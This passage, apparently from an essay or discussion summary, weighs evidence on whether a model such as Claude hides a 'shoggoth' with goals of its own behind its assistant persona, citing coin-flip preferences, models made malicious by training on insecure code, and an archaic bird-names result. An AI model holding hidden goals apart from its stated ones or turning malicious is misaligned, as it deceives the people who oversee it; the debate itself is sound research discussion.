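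Consistent goals outside conversations would be evidence for a shoggoth, especially if those goals differed from the assistant's. Claude's coin flips aren't such evidence, because they favored the tasks the assistant prefers.

Both sides would also be more convincing if they wrote down which faults they expected in the next heavily trained model before anyone tested it. Another commenter complained that the persona account could have explained the opposite of much of its evidence. If training on insecure code hadn't made models malicious, the account's supporters could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. The reply was that many of the training examples were too blatant to look like carelessness, and the commenter conceded that the archaic bird names were harder to explain away. But both results were already known when Marks and colleagues wrote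 their post.
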